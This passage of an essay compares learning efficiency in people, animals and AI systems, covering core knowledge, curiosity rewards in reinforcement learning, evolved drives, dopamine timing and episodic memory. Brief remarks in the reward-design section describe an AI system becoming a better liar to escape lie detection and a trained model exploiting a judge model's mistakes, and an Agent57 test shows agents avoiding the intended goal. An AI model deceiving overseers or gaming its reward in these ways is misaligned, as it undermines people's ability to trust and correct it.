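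The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed that people inherit a small set of systems, which she calls core knowledge. Four of them deal with objects, other agents and their goals, number, and the layout of places, and she has suggested a fifth for social partners. Her theory doesn't fit neatly with either view, because the systems are few but each is specialised.

In 2009 Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues tested the number system in babies at most a few days old. Each baby listened for about two minutes to groups of either four or twelve syllables, such as "tu-tu-tu-tu". The researchers stretched the syllables in the smaller groups so that every group lasted equally long. Each baby then saw pictures of four or twelve coloured shapes while the sounds continued. The babies looked longer when the number of shapes matched the number of syllables. The effect also appeared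 with six and eighteen, but it was weaker with four and eight.

The babies had almost no experience of seeing objects, and they had to match something they heard with something they saw. This is good evidence of an inborn sense of approximate number. It may not take much of the genome to produce this sense, though. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found that some units in an image-recognition network that still had its random starting weights responded to particular numbers of dots.

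Most experiments on objects use babies who are at least two months old and have been awake for hundreds of hours, so it is harder to rule out learning. But babies' expectations about objects seem to help them learn. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that appeared to pass through a solid wall. These babies were better at learning which sound went with the toy than babies who had seen the wall stop it. They also tended to bang the toy against a surface, while babies who had seen a toy apparently float in mid-air tended to drop it.

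### One trial or ten thousand

If inherited structure makes learning efficient, an animal should learn some things much faster than others. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, found that learning speeds differ by a factor of about 10,000, even within one species. Meister measured learning in bits, where a task that requires an animal to match each of m situations with the right one of n actions contains m log₂ n bits.

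A mouse in a maze can learn a route worth about 9 bits after ten rewards, or nearly one bit per reward. In a common laboratory task, a mouse has to turn a wheel left or right depending on where a pattern appears on a screen. This contains only 2 bits, but after about 10,000 trials mice still choose correctly only 85% of the time. They have then learned

2 × (1 + 0.85 log₂ 0.85 + 0.15 log₂ 0.15) ≈ 0.78 bits

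or less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per trial. The complexity of the task can't explain this. What matters is whether it resembles something mice do in nature, such as finding their way, feeding or escaping.

Meister offers a psychological explanation and a neural one. The psychological one is that a mouse should be reluctant to connect a picture on a screen with turning a wheel to get water, because the two are unrelated in nature. If the connection is 1,000 times less plausible than a familiar one, the mouse should need 1,000 times stronger evidence to accept it, and Meister thinks this could account for thousands of trials. But evidence from separate trials multiplies, so if each trial doubled the odds that the connection was real, ten trials would make up the 1,000-fold difference. Implausibility can therefore explain the delay only if each trial counts as very weak evidence, perhaps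 because so many accidental connections compete with the real one.

The neural explanation seems more promising. As far as biologists know, the change in a synapse depends mainly on the activity of the two neurons it joins and on chemical signals such as those for reward. Suppose one neuron responds only to a certain smell and another only triggers running away. A single painful experience can strengthen the synapse between them, so that the animal flees from that smell in future. But if the smell activates thousands of neurons that also respond to other smells, strengthening their connections interferes with what the animal already knows. One-trial learning therefore requires neurons that already respond to the right things.

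The genome provides some of these representations. The circuits of the retina, which pick out edges and movement, develop with little experience. There are far too many kinds of object for evolution to have built in a detector for each, so the brain has to learn the rest slowly, by noticing which features occur together. Meister predicted that if mice spent weeks with the pictures from a laboratory task without rewards, they would later learn the task much faster. Lin Zhong and colleagues reported such an effect in *Nature* in 2025. Mice that had first explored virtual corridors without rewards learned to tell the corridors' wall patterns apart more quickly than mice that hadn't.

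Evolution can also prepare an animal to learn particular connections. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour but not the lights and clicks, while rats that got an electric shock did the opposite. This fast learning relies on a specialised part, which supports the many-parts camp.

But people also learn card games quickly, and evolution can't have prepared them for those in this way. Meister points out that a teacher can explain the rules in minutes, while a monkey would need months to work them out from rewards. The explanation rules out nearly all the wrong possibilities at once, though inherited abilities may help people understand the teacher.

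### Six million years from the chimpanzee

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. People who think human learning relies on a few simple mechanisms argue that evolution hasn't had time since then to add many new parts, so whatever makes human intelligence special must be fairly simple.

Dynomight puts the human and chimpanzee genomes at around 96% identical, counting insertions and deletions. The remaining 4% of 3.1 billion base pairs is about 31 megabytes, and perhaps half of that changed in the human lineage. Most of those changes probably have no effect, but 15 megabytes is still hundreds of times the size of Knoche's training program.

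Time sets a tighter limit. Six or seven million years is about 250,000 generations. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated in 1957 that selection could complete about one gene replacement every 300 generations, which would allow only about 800 replacements for the whole body. Later geneticists have argued that selection can work faster. Even at Haldane's rate, dozens of those replacements could have changed how people learn.

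The argument also covers only what humans have and chimpanzees lack, so it can't show that the machinery they share is simple. Zador accepts that human intelligence may be a small step beyond a mouse's, but he expects mouse-level intelligence to be the hard part to build because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on it. Byrnes and Zador can therefore both be right that the last step was short and still disagree about how many parts came before it.

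That last step may not have required a new learning mechanism. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and growing more of the same tissue could take only a few genetic changes. Byrnes also points to culture, which was slow to start because early humans gained little from sharing ideas without listeners or from listening to people who had no ideas to share.

Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* attributes human advances mainly to culture. As *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* summarises the argument, other animals lose most of what they learn when they die, while people pass part of it on. Each generation can then start with more knowledge than the last without any change in the learning algorithm.

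Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised among people don't become like people. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team raised a chimpanzee called Nim with human carers and taught him sign language. He learned more than 100 signs, but Terrace concluded that Nim mostly imitated his teachers and never learned to form sentences. People must inherit something that lets them take part in culture.

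In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity, and cause and effect. The children did far better at learning a solution by watching someone else and at following what another person was trying to communicate. At that age, the main human advantage seems to be in learning from others, and that advantage could depend on a few inherited changes or on many.

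Culture also explains less of the gap between people and machines than of the gap between people and chimpanzees. It gives a child better material to learn from, but a language model trains on far more of it, including explanations written for students. If good teaching fully explained human learning efficiency, the model should need less data than the child.

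## Motivation: one curiosity signal or many evolved drives?

Motivation affects how much data a learner needs because it influences what the learner pays attention to, tries and remembers. Some researchers think a general drive such as curiosity could provide most of the motivation a machine needs. Others think evolution gave people many separate drives, each suited to something children had to learn.

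Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row and resets at the first mistake. Random guessing succeeds about once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. A person who remembers each mistake and chooses the other option next time needs at most 21 attempts, because each failure reveals one correct choice and 20 failures reveal them all. On average, half the first guesses are right, so the person needs 11 attempts.

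This takes both memory and a reason to try something new. A program that learns only from reward gets none until the lock opens, so before then it has no basis for preferring left or right at any step. A curious program would also get a small reward for getting further than before. Curiosity wouldn't help if the lock reset only after all 20 choices, because the reset wouldn't show where the mistake was. Even a person with a perfect memory would then need about half a million attempts on average.

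### Curiosity in a few lines

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* resembles the lock, because the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. DQN, the DeepMind program described earlier, explored by making random moves. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN still had a score of zero after 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play.

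Researchers therefore added an intrinsic reward, which a program generates for itself when it meets something new or surprising:

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

Here rᵉ is the reward from the game, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets the weight given to novelty. The program in *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) stored its recent experiences and got a reward for reaching situations unlike them. It averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*, another game with rare rewards. No earlier program had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-written knowledge of the game.

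Its successor, Agent57, was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari test. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, give its intrinsic reward as

rⁱ = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor is high when a situation is new in the current game, and α is high when the situation has been rare throughout training. The multiplier stays between 1 and 5, so the agent is still rewarded for revisiting a familiar room when a new game begins. Agent57 also learns 32 ways of playing, which differ in how much weight they give to curiosity and to later rewards, and uses whichever is working best.

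The formula helped the program finish games that earlier programs couldn't, but it didn't make learning efficient. Agent57 needed 5 billion frames, or more than two and a half years of continuous play, to beat the human score on 51 games. The last game, *Skiing*, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. The main problem there was delayed feedback rather than a lack of curiosity. The penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, so the program has to work out which early move caused it.

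Better memory can improve exploration more than extra curiosity does. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a program that stores promising places and returns to them before exploring further. Without game-specific knowledge, it averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with about 11,500 for the best curiosity-driven programs of the time. But it could return to a place by reloading a saved game, which people can't do in real life.

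Curiosity can also get in the way. To test part of Agent57, the researchers put a program in a room containing only a coin and ended the round when it picked up the coin. The most curious versions scored highest on their own objective if they avoided the coin and visited the rest of the room.

### Static on a television

The simplest curiosity signal rewards a program for observations it didn't predict. But television static stays unpredictable however long the program watches it, so the program may never move on. Hou, An and Du (2025) explain in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that such a program doesn't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. More experience can reduce its uncertainty about how a door works, but not the randomness of static.

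They reward learning progress instead:

rⁱ = expected prediction error before the latest update − prediction error now

For static, the two errors are about equal, so the reward is close to zero. It is also close to zero for anything the program already predicts well. The reward is highest where the program's predictions are improving fastest. In tests with added noise, a program using this rule explored more of a 3D maze than competing programs and got higher scores on Atari games.

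*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of networks to predict what will happen next, and rewards a program for going where their predictions differ. The predictions differ for things the networks haven't learned yet. In front of static, the networks all learn to predict the average picture, so their predictions match and the reward disappears. The reward for each step in a plan also leaves out any differences that earlier steps should already resolve. Otherwise, in a maze, the program could plan to spend every step at one confusing junction.

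In three puzzle tasks with a noisy television, the methods that didn't compare several networks almost stopped succeeding, while this program kept succeeding. In one maze without noise, however, a program that simply sought out varied situations succeeded about twice as often as this one.

A programmer can write any of these rewards in a few lines, not counting the networks they rely on. But a short mechanism can still take a long time to find. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a form of artificial curiosity in 1991, and researchers were still improving the idea 35 years later.

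People seem to avoid the worst of this problem. In 2021 Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people choose between several learning tasks, one of which was impossible to learn. The models that best fitted their choices included people's sense of their own progress. In 2012 Celeste Kidd and colleagues found that seven- and eight-month-old babies tended to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising.

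### What curiosity does for people

When Stahl and Feigenson surprised babies with a toy that passed through a wall, the babies learned better than usual about that toy but not about a different toy introduced afterwards, so general excitement can't explain the result. In 2022 Jasmin Perez and Feigenson found that babies lost their extra interest in such a toy once they had seen an explanation for the impossible event.

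This event can surprise a baby only if the baby already expects walls to be solid. That expectation could be inborn or, as Dupoux and colleagues suggest, learned from watching the world. The experiment is good evidence that surprise directs learning, but the drive behind that learning could be one general signal that responds whenever an event violates what the baby already expects.

Curiosity also improves adults' memory. In 2014 Matthias Gruber, Bernard Gelman and Charan Ranganath asked people how curious they were about the answers to trivia questions. Later, they remembered about 71% of the answers they had been curious about and 54% of the others. They were also slightly better at remembering unrelated faces that had appeared while they waited for an answer they were curious about. They may have remembered the answers better because they already knew more about the subjects that interested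 them, but that wouldn't explain why they remembered the faces better.

The improvement from 54% to 71% in the trivia experiment is useful but only a factor of 1.3, whereas the person at the lock needed about 50,000 times fewer attempts than someone choosing at random. Everyone in the trivia experiment saw the same material, but at the lock, curiosity changed what the person tried and therefore what they learned from. This suggests that motivation saves data mainly by helping a learner choose what to learn from, and much less by making each example more memorable.

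Developers do most of this choosing for a language model. They collect and filter its text, then decide which tasks to train it on. A child who is bored with a familiar book can put it down, but a model in pretraining processes whatever text comes next, including much that it can already predict.

### Wanting to learn from other people

Children's social motives direct them towards particularly useful data. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu had Mandarin speakers read to nine-month-old American babies and play with them for about five hours over 12 sessions. Afterwards, the babies could distinguish two Mandarin sounds about as well as babies in Taiwan. Other babies, who got the same material from video or audio recordings, showed no measurable learning.

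The babies may have been more motivated to listen to a live speaker. But a live speaker also looks at the toys she is naming and responds when the baby looks at something else, so the recordings lacked information as well as company. In 2018 Sarah Lytle and colleagues found that babies showed more signs of learning from videos when another baby was with them. This fits the idea that company itself helps, since the videos contained the same information either way.

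In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that people imitate others because they want to. Someone may want to try skateboarding when a friend takes it up, but is less likely to when a person they despise does. Byrnes traces this to inborn social drives. A language model can imitate people without such drives because pretraining directly adjusts it to produce the kind of text people wrote.

A desire to imitate therefore can't by itself explain why a child needs less language than a model, but choosing whom to imitate could explain part of the difference. Children who copy people they admire will often copy someone skilled, while a model learns from both good and bad writers unless its developers filter the text.

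### Many training signals

Marblestone suggested that evolution gave the brain many loss functions for different areas and ages, and he thinks AI researchers have neglected these training signals. In 2025 he told Patel that researchers had worked hard on networks and methods for adjusting their weights, but usually trained the networks with simple loss functions, such as one that measures errors in predicting the next token. He compares the brain's loss and reward functions to a large amount of computer code.

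Survival and reproduction would be poor rewards to learn from directly, because an animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it. In an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone describes the intermediate rewards evolution seems to have provided. Food and warmth feel good at once, and play is enjoyable long before the skills it teaches are useful. Beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns. So two animals with similar learning machinery could learn very different things.

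The essay builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do little at birth but learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inborn. It provides reflexes, drives and the rewards that train the learning subsystem.

This raises a problem, because people react strongly to things the steering subsystem can't recognise. A person may panic on hearing "there's a spider on your back", although no one is born knowing the word "spider". The genome can't specify which neurons will represent the word, since that depends on what each person learns. Marblestone uses this example to explain Byrnes's solution.

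When something small and dark moves quickly towards a child, an inborn detector in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem, can react before the cortex has identified the object. The steering subsystem then makes the child flinch and produces a negative reward. The child learns from that reward to avoid similar situations, but doesn't yet fear the word.

Meanwhile, a circuit that Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor learns to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex just before it. The flinch then serves as the correct answer. Connections from neurons that helped predict it get stronger, and connections from irrelevant neurons get weaker.

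The cortex has also been learning about spiders from pictures, stories and conversation. Some of its neurons respond to the general idea of a spider, whether the child sees one or hears the word. Once the Thought Assessor responds to those neurons, the word alone can trigger a reaction. The child may need only a few frights to learn this fear, because most of what it knows about spiders came from experiences without reward or punishment.

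Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each predicting a different inborn reaction, such as laughing, crying or getting goosebumps. But the assessors could all learn by the same rule, in which case the number of specialised parts would depend mostly on how many inborn detectors and reactions there are.

A program by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman (2012) shows that a system can use a simple inborn cue to learn something more complicated. The program was given videos without labels for hands or gaze directions, and it detected moments when one thing made another move. It treated whatever started the movement as a probable hand, and used these examples to learn what hands look like. It then learned to tell which way a face was looking, on the assumption that people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

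The evidence from brains is less direct. Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that an unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would make sense if evolution had built many separate drives there. But these areas also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, so the variety may have little to do with learning.

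Songbirds provide a clearer example of a specialised training signal. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises until its own song resembles it. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the memory. This signal weakens when the bird sings to a potential mate, so the bird stops correcting its song and performs what it has learned. Fruit flies have about 20 types of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of a learning centre.

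These animals clearly have more than one kind of reward. But a special reward doesn't always make learning fast, since a young bird still practises its song thousands of times.

### The time between rewards

The standard view is that dopamine tracks errors in predicting reward. On this view, each experience changes an animal's expectations a little, so more experiences in the same time should produce more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirsty mice that heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water, and counted the trials until the mice began to lick when they heard the tone.

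| Gap between trials | Trials needed | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 minute | 94 | 1.6 hours |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 1.4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 3.6 hours |

When rewards were up to ten minutes apart, mice learned from each one in proportion to the time since the last, so removing nine out of ten rewards did not change how long they took to learn. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 trials with one-minute gaps but after 3.6 trials with ten-minute gaps. The rule failed with one-hour gaps, where it predicted that the mice would need only 1.3 trials.

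The mice with longer gaps also had fewer trials each day, which could have given them more time to consolidate each memory overnight. To rule this out, the researchers gave another group only six trials a day with one-minute gaps. These mice learned as slowly as those that had 50 trials a day.

Burke and colleagues explain the rule by supposing that mice learn backwards from each reward. The mouse first learns how often the tone came before a reward, p(tone | reward), and then converts this into how often a reward follows the tone:

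p(reward | tone) = p(tone | reward) × p(reward) / p(tone)

In a changing world, this works only if both parts of the calculation cover the same period. If rewards are rare, each one has to count for more.

Some recent findings fit this theory less neatly. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) accounts for similar kinds of learning with forward predictions, in which the mouse learns directly how well a cue predicts a reward. *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations* (Kingsbury, May and Uchida, 2026) reports the standard error signal in mice deciding when to leave one water source for another. But a theory that explains these results would still have to account for the effect of spacing.

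The results complicate measuring sample efficiency, because a mouse can seem ten times as efficient if its rewards are ten times as far apart. This may have affected Meister's comparison of a maze with a wheel-turning task, in which learning speeds differed by a factor of about 10,000. Mice in the maze could get water at most once every 90 seconds, while trials in the wheel task can be only a few seconds apart. If the same rule applies, spacing could explain a factor of perhaps 20, leaving a factor of 500 unexplained.

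A programmer could easily make a program learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. This probably wouldn't help much. The mice needed fewer examples but didn't learn any sooner, and a program with plenty of examples could use them all.

There may also be several dopamine signals that track rewards over different timescales. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive* describes research in which some dopamine neurons tracked rewards expected within seconds and others tracked rewards a minute or more away. Agent57 similarly learns with different weightings of future rewards, using only one learning rule.

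### Would human drives make AI more efficient?

Byrnes developed much of the theory that Marblestone relies on, but doesn't think it explains human learning efficiency. In a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he wrote that people can do many things that language models can't, such as starting and running a company, but that reward functions don't explain the difference. He thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough for an AI system far more capable than any person.

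In his post, Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, the program will become extremely good at losing instead. This small change alters what the program learns to do, but there is no obvious reason it should greatly change how much practice the program needs.

Board games suit this argument because every game ends with a result. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a program can explore for hundreds of hours without any feedback, and changing the reward function makes a huge difference. Byrnes could answer that a simple curiosity reward solves that problem too. Marblestone needs to show that a detailed set of human drives would reduce the data needed much more than curiosity alone, and nobody has yet tested this in a machine that learns as broadly as a child.

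Learning to drive a car doesn't seem to depend on special evolved drives either. People learn it quickly partly because of the experience they already have by their teens. Someone replying to Byrnes pointed out another reason: engineers have spent more than a century adapting cars, roads and signs to human abilities, which makes driving easier to learn without changing anything in the learner's brain.

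Algebra is harder for Marblestone to explain. The drives that helped people's ancestors survive probably don't include a detector for correctly solved equations. Thought Assessors could connect those drives to algebra, so that a student works hard to earn praise or avoid embarrassment. That would explain why the student practises, but not why ten worked examples might be enough. In Nam and McClelland's experiment, some adults learned a Sudoku technique within about ten puzzles, though they had no inborn drive to solve Sudoku.

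General curiosity applies to algebra more easily than specialised drives do, since a student can enjoy making progress in any subject. It could help the student choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Specialised drives probably matter most in early childhood, when they direct a baby towards faces, speech and objects it can handle. An adult learning algebra still benefits from the language and knowledge that those drives helped them acquire.

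### Which drives could a programmer write?

Some human drives would be easy to give to a machine, while others depend on things that no one knows how to define.

| Drive | What the program has to detect | How hard it is to write |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking surprise | Errors in its predictions | One line, but static can trap the program |
| Seeking learning progress | Whether those errors are getting smaller | A few lines and an extra network |
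| Staying charged and undamaged | Battery level and force on its sensors | A few lines |
| Looking at faces | A face-like pattern | A simple template or an existing face detector |
| Copying a song | How far its own notes are from a stored recording | A short program |
| Wanting respect from admired people | Whom it admires and what they think of it | No known method |
| Caring about other people | How they really are, not just how they seem | No known method |

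Byrnes illustrates the difficulty of the last two in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. A programmer might want to punish a system for lying, but the code can punish only the lies it detects, so the system could avoid punishment by becoming a better liar.

Even narrow practical goals can be hard to turn into rewards. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that the most accurate reward is often 1 for success and 0 for anything else, which gives a learner little guidance before it succeeds. Experts therefore add intermediate rewards by trial and error, and these can encourage the wrong behaviour. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight basic checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

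In 2026, Byrnes told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he had spent years trying to understand how human social instincts work. He has some hypotheses, but nobody yet knows how to write such instincts as code. In *Reward Function Design*, he writes that these instincts seem to prove that a reward function can produce people who aren't ruthless.

Developers may not have to write these drives by hand. They already use language models to judge whether another model's answer is kind, honest or helpful, using principles written in ordinary English. A model trained on enough human writing can often recognise kindness, even though nobody has defined it in code. But the judge can make mistakes that the model being trained learns to exploit.

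It also doesn't solve the problem of learning from little data. The judge has to learn from trillions of tokens before it can guide anything else, while a newborn starts paying attention to faces and voices almost immediately. A developer who wanted social drives to reduce the data needed for early learning would have to build simple versions that work from the start, much as Ullman's program used movement to find hands.

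## Episodic memory: learning from a single event

Episodic memory is memory of particular events, which people store after a single exposure. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished it from semantic memory, or general knowledge. Knowing that bakeries sell bread is semantic memory, while remembering this morning's queue at the bakery is episodic.

Episodic memory can reduce the data a person needs, because they can use a stored event for a purpose they didn't have at the time. Suppose someone passes a shoe-repair shop on the way to a new dentist. Their shoes are fine, so they don't need the shop. A month later they need a spare key. They know that shoe repairers often cut keys, remember the shop, and go straight there. If the town has 40 streets and only one such shop, a person without that memory would have to search about 20 streets on average.

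Latent learning means picking up information that doesn't help with the current task but may help with a later one. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, describe the classic experiments, which began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When researchers later put them back hungry or thirsty, they ran to the right place.

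### What a summary leaves out

Storing whole events is expensive, and a summary is often just as good. Brown (2023), in *Episodic Memory and Unrestricted Learning*, gives the example of an animal that collects nectar. To learn how much nectar a spot usually has, it needs only a running average:

new average = ((t − 1) × old average + Yₜ) / t

Here t is the number of visits so far and Yₜ is the amount of nectar on the latest visit. The result is exactly the average the animal would get by remembering every visit, so the separate memories seem pointless.

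They become useful when the learner needs a different model. Suppose that nectar depends on the distance from the centre of the garden, X₁, and on the light, X₂, and that distance matters more in bright light:

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + a₃X₁X₂

To estimate the four numbers a₀ to a₃, the learner needs the nectar, distance and light from the same visits. It can try the new model at once if it has stored 100 visits. If it kept only an average, it has to start collecting again, and it will have the same problem with the next model.

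Brown calls learning that can keep adding complexity in this way "unrestricted learning". It needs detailed memories, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. It also needs memories of separate events, because averaging removes the differences that a new model has to explain.

A learner could avoid this by tracking every possible model from the start, but there are far too many. Four variables have 543 possible causal structures, and five have more than 29,000. Nagy, Orban and Wu propose in *Interplay of episodic and semantic memory arises from adaptive compression* that people track one model, or very few, and keep a detailed record of surprising events in case the model is wrong. In their example, someone's coffee suddenly tastes terrible because they filled the pot with cold water. If they had always thought water temperature was irrelevant and never remembered it, they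 couldn't work out what had changed.

Ordinary events need less storage, because general knowledge can fill in the missing details. In a simulation by Nagy and Orbán, a program had to work out how many categories a series of examples came from. When it kept only a summary, it often found too few categories unless the examples arrived in a helpful order. Storing even a small number of past examples greatly improved its results.

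These arguments explain how episodic memory could reduce the amount of data a learner needs, but not how much it does so for people. People forget most events and reconstruct the rest partly from what they already believe, which is a problem if episodic memory is meant to correct those beliefs. Brown answers that the unusual details tend to survive. For example, someone who thinks of an uncle as grumpy can still remember the day the uncle wore a Hawaiian shirt and enjoyed himself.

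### A fast store and a slow one

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explained why a brain might need separate systems for events and general knowledge. In their theory, the hippocampus stores a new event quickly, then replays it in the cortex many times. Each replay changes the cortex's connections slightly, and general knowledge builds up from these changes.

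The two systems need different learning rates. A very simple learner might update its expectation m after each observation x like this:

m ← m + α(x − m)

The learning rate α sets how far each observation moves the expectation. Suppose a bus journey usually takes 30 minutes, but today it took 60. With α = 0.5, the learner now expects 45 minutes, which is a mistake if the cause was a single accident. With α = 0.01, it expects 30.3 minutes, so its average stays reliable but retains almost nothing about today. If a bridge has closed and every journey now takes an hour, the learner with α = 0.01 needs 69 journeys before it expects 45 minutes.

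Replay lets the slow learner get more from each journey. If it updates ten times per journey, once on the bus and nine times in replay, seven journeys are enough.

For learning a single number, a higher learning rate would work just as well. But the same connections in the cortex store many things, and a large change made for one can damage the others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. McClelland and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had learned about birds and fish. When they trained it only on penguins, which are birds that swim, it learned quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals. Mixing penguins with the earlier examples slowed the learning but prevented this loss. The hippocampus can learn fast because it stores each event in a small and largely separate set of cells.

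Experiments on rats support the idea of replay. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had been active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which replay usually occurs, and the rats did worse at learning a maze. The interruption may have disturbed other processes too, but the result is good evidence that something in those bursts helps learning.

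In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland later gave replay a wider role. The brain can replay some events more often than others, depending on its goals, so a rare but important event can have a large effect on learning.

AI developers have copied the basic mechanism. Dharshan Kumaran told R&D World that DeepMind's game-playing networks used a store of recent play, similar to the hippocampus, and mixed old episodes with new ones. One of these networks, DQN, still learned far more slowly than people, so replay alone doesn't produce human efficiency.

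### Synapses that change in one trial

To store a one-off event, the brain needs synapses that can change after a single exposure. In the traditional account, known as Hebbian learning, a synapse gets stronger when the neurons on either side of it are repeatedly active within milliseconds of each other. *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* points out that this need for repetition makes memory for one-off events hard to explain.

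Experiments on place cells in mice have revealed a faster process, behavioural timescale plasticity. As a mouse runs along a track, signals from the entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus, can set off a long electrical pulse in a place cell. The pulse strengthens connections from other cells that were active within several seconds before or after it. When the mouse next approaches that spot, the same cells become active and the place cell responds. Researchers can also produce the effect by injecting current into the cell, so the pulse is a cause of the change.

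The change is sudden, but it doesn't always happen on the first visit. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, silent cells began responding to a place after an average of about 23 laps, though each cell's change took only a single lap. A second pulse can also replace a cell's response to one place with a response to a nearby one. A lasting memory of an event must therefore depend on many cells. These experiments don't show that a mouse can recall what happened on a particular lap.

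*The calcitron* reduces the process to a simple rule. When the pulse arrives, the connections active with it get stronger and all the others get weaker. This gives some support to the many-parts view, because the hippocampus seems to have its own learning rule. But a programmer could write the simplified rule in a few lines, so this part isn't hard to reproduce.

### Adults who lose the ability to store events

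In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus and some of the surrounding tissue from both sides of his brain. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., was 27. Afterwards he could hardly form any new memories of events. His IQ remained above average, and he could still hold a conversation and learn new physical skills.

Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, describe an attempt to teach H.M. eight rare words, such as "quotidian". Healthy people learned them in an average of 7.3 trials. H.M. had learned none after 20 trials, when the researchers stopped, and they estimated that he would have needed 335. If so, his sample efficiency for new words was about 46 times lower than normal, though the estimate extrapolates far beyond the 20 trials. In another study, an amnesic patient needed 48 trials to learn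 material that healthy people learned in four.

Damage of this kind slows some kinds of learning more than others. Duff and colleagues also describe an experiment in which four patients told a friend or spouse how to arrange cards showing abstract shapes. The patients invented names for the shapes, such as "siesta man" for one that looked like a person leaning against a tree. They got faster at the same rate as healthy people and still retained what they had learned six months later. But when their partners chose the names, the patients learned little. The hippocampus seems most important for connecting things that have no obvious relation, such as an unfamiliar word and its meaning.

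The adults in these studies had grown up with a working hippocampus. Their cases show that people can use knowledge without being able to store new events, but not whether anyone could acquire a normal amount of knowledge without that ability.

### Children who grow up with little episodic memory

*Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (1997), by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues, describes three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The damage occurred at birth in one, by age four in another and at nine in the third. They could barely remember everyday events, but all three went to mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

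Doctors now call this condition developmental amnesia. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, report on 18 patients whose average IQ was 95, close to the population average of 100. On a similar scale for memory, they averaged only 61, while healthy people of the same ages averaged 108. The patients did well on tests of vocabulary and of how things are related.

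One patient, Jon, often visited the laboratory by underground train. One day the station lift was broken, and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift as usual. Asked how he knew, he answered, "I always take the lift!" He had learned what usually happened without remembering the trips he had learned it from.

This is strong evidence against the claim that episodic memory is essential for general intelligence. These children also learned to speak normally, presumably from roughly as much language as other children hear. If so, episodic memory can't be the main reason that a child needs so much less language than a language model.

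Some of their episodic memory may have survived, because the 18 patients still had some hippocampal tissue. Their hippocampi were 28% to 62% smaller than normal, but Duff and colleagues note that a loss of about 40% may mean nearly all the neurons have died. Young brains may also reorganise after an injury, which would help explain why these children learn more facts than adults with similar damage. It wouldn't change the conclusion that a person can become generally competent with very poor memory for events.

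Duff and colleagues raise the more serious objection that vocabulary tests measure what a child has learned over years of hearing the same words. A slow learner could catch up on these tests and still fail a test of episodic memory, which measures what someone remembers from a single session. These patients do learn new facts slowly in the laboratory. In one study, healthy people could reliably recall a set of new facts after three trials, but Jon could recall only half of them after six.

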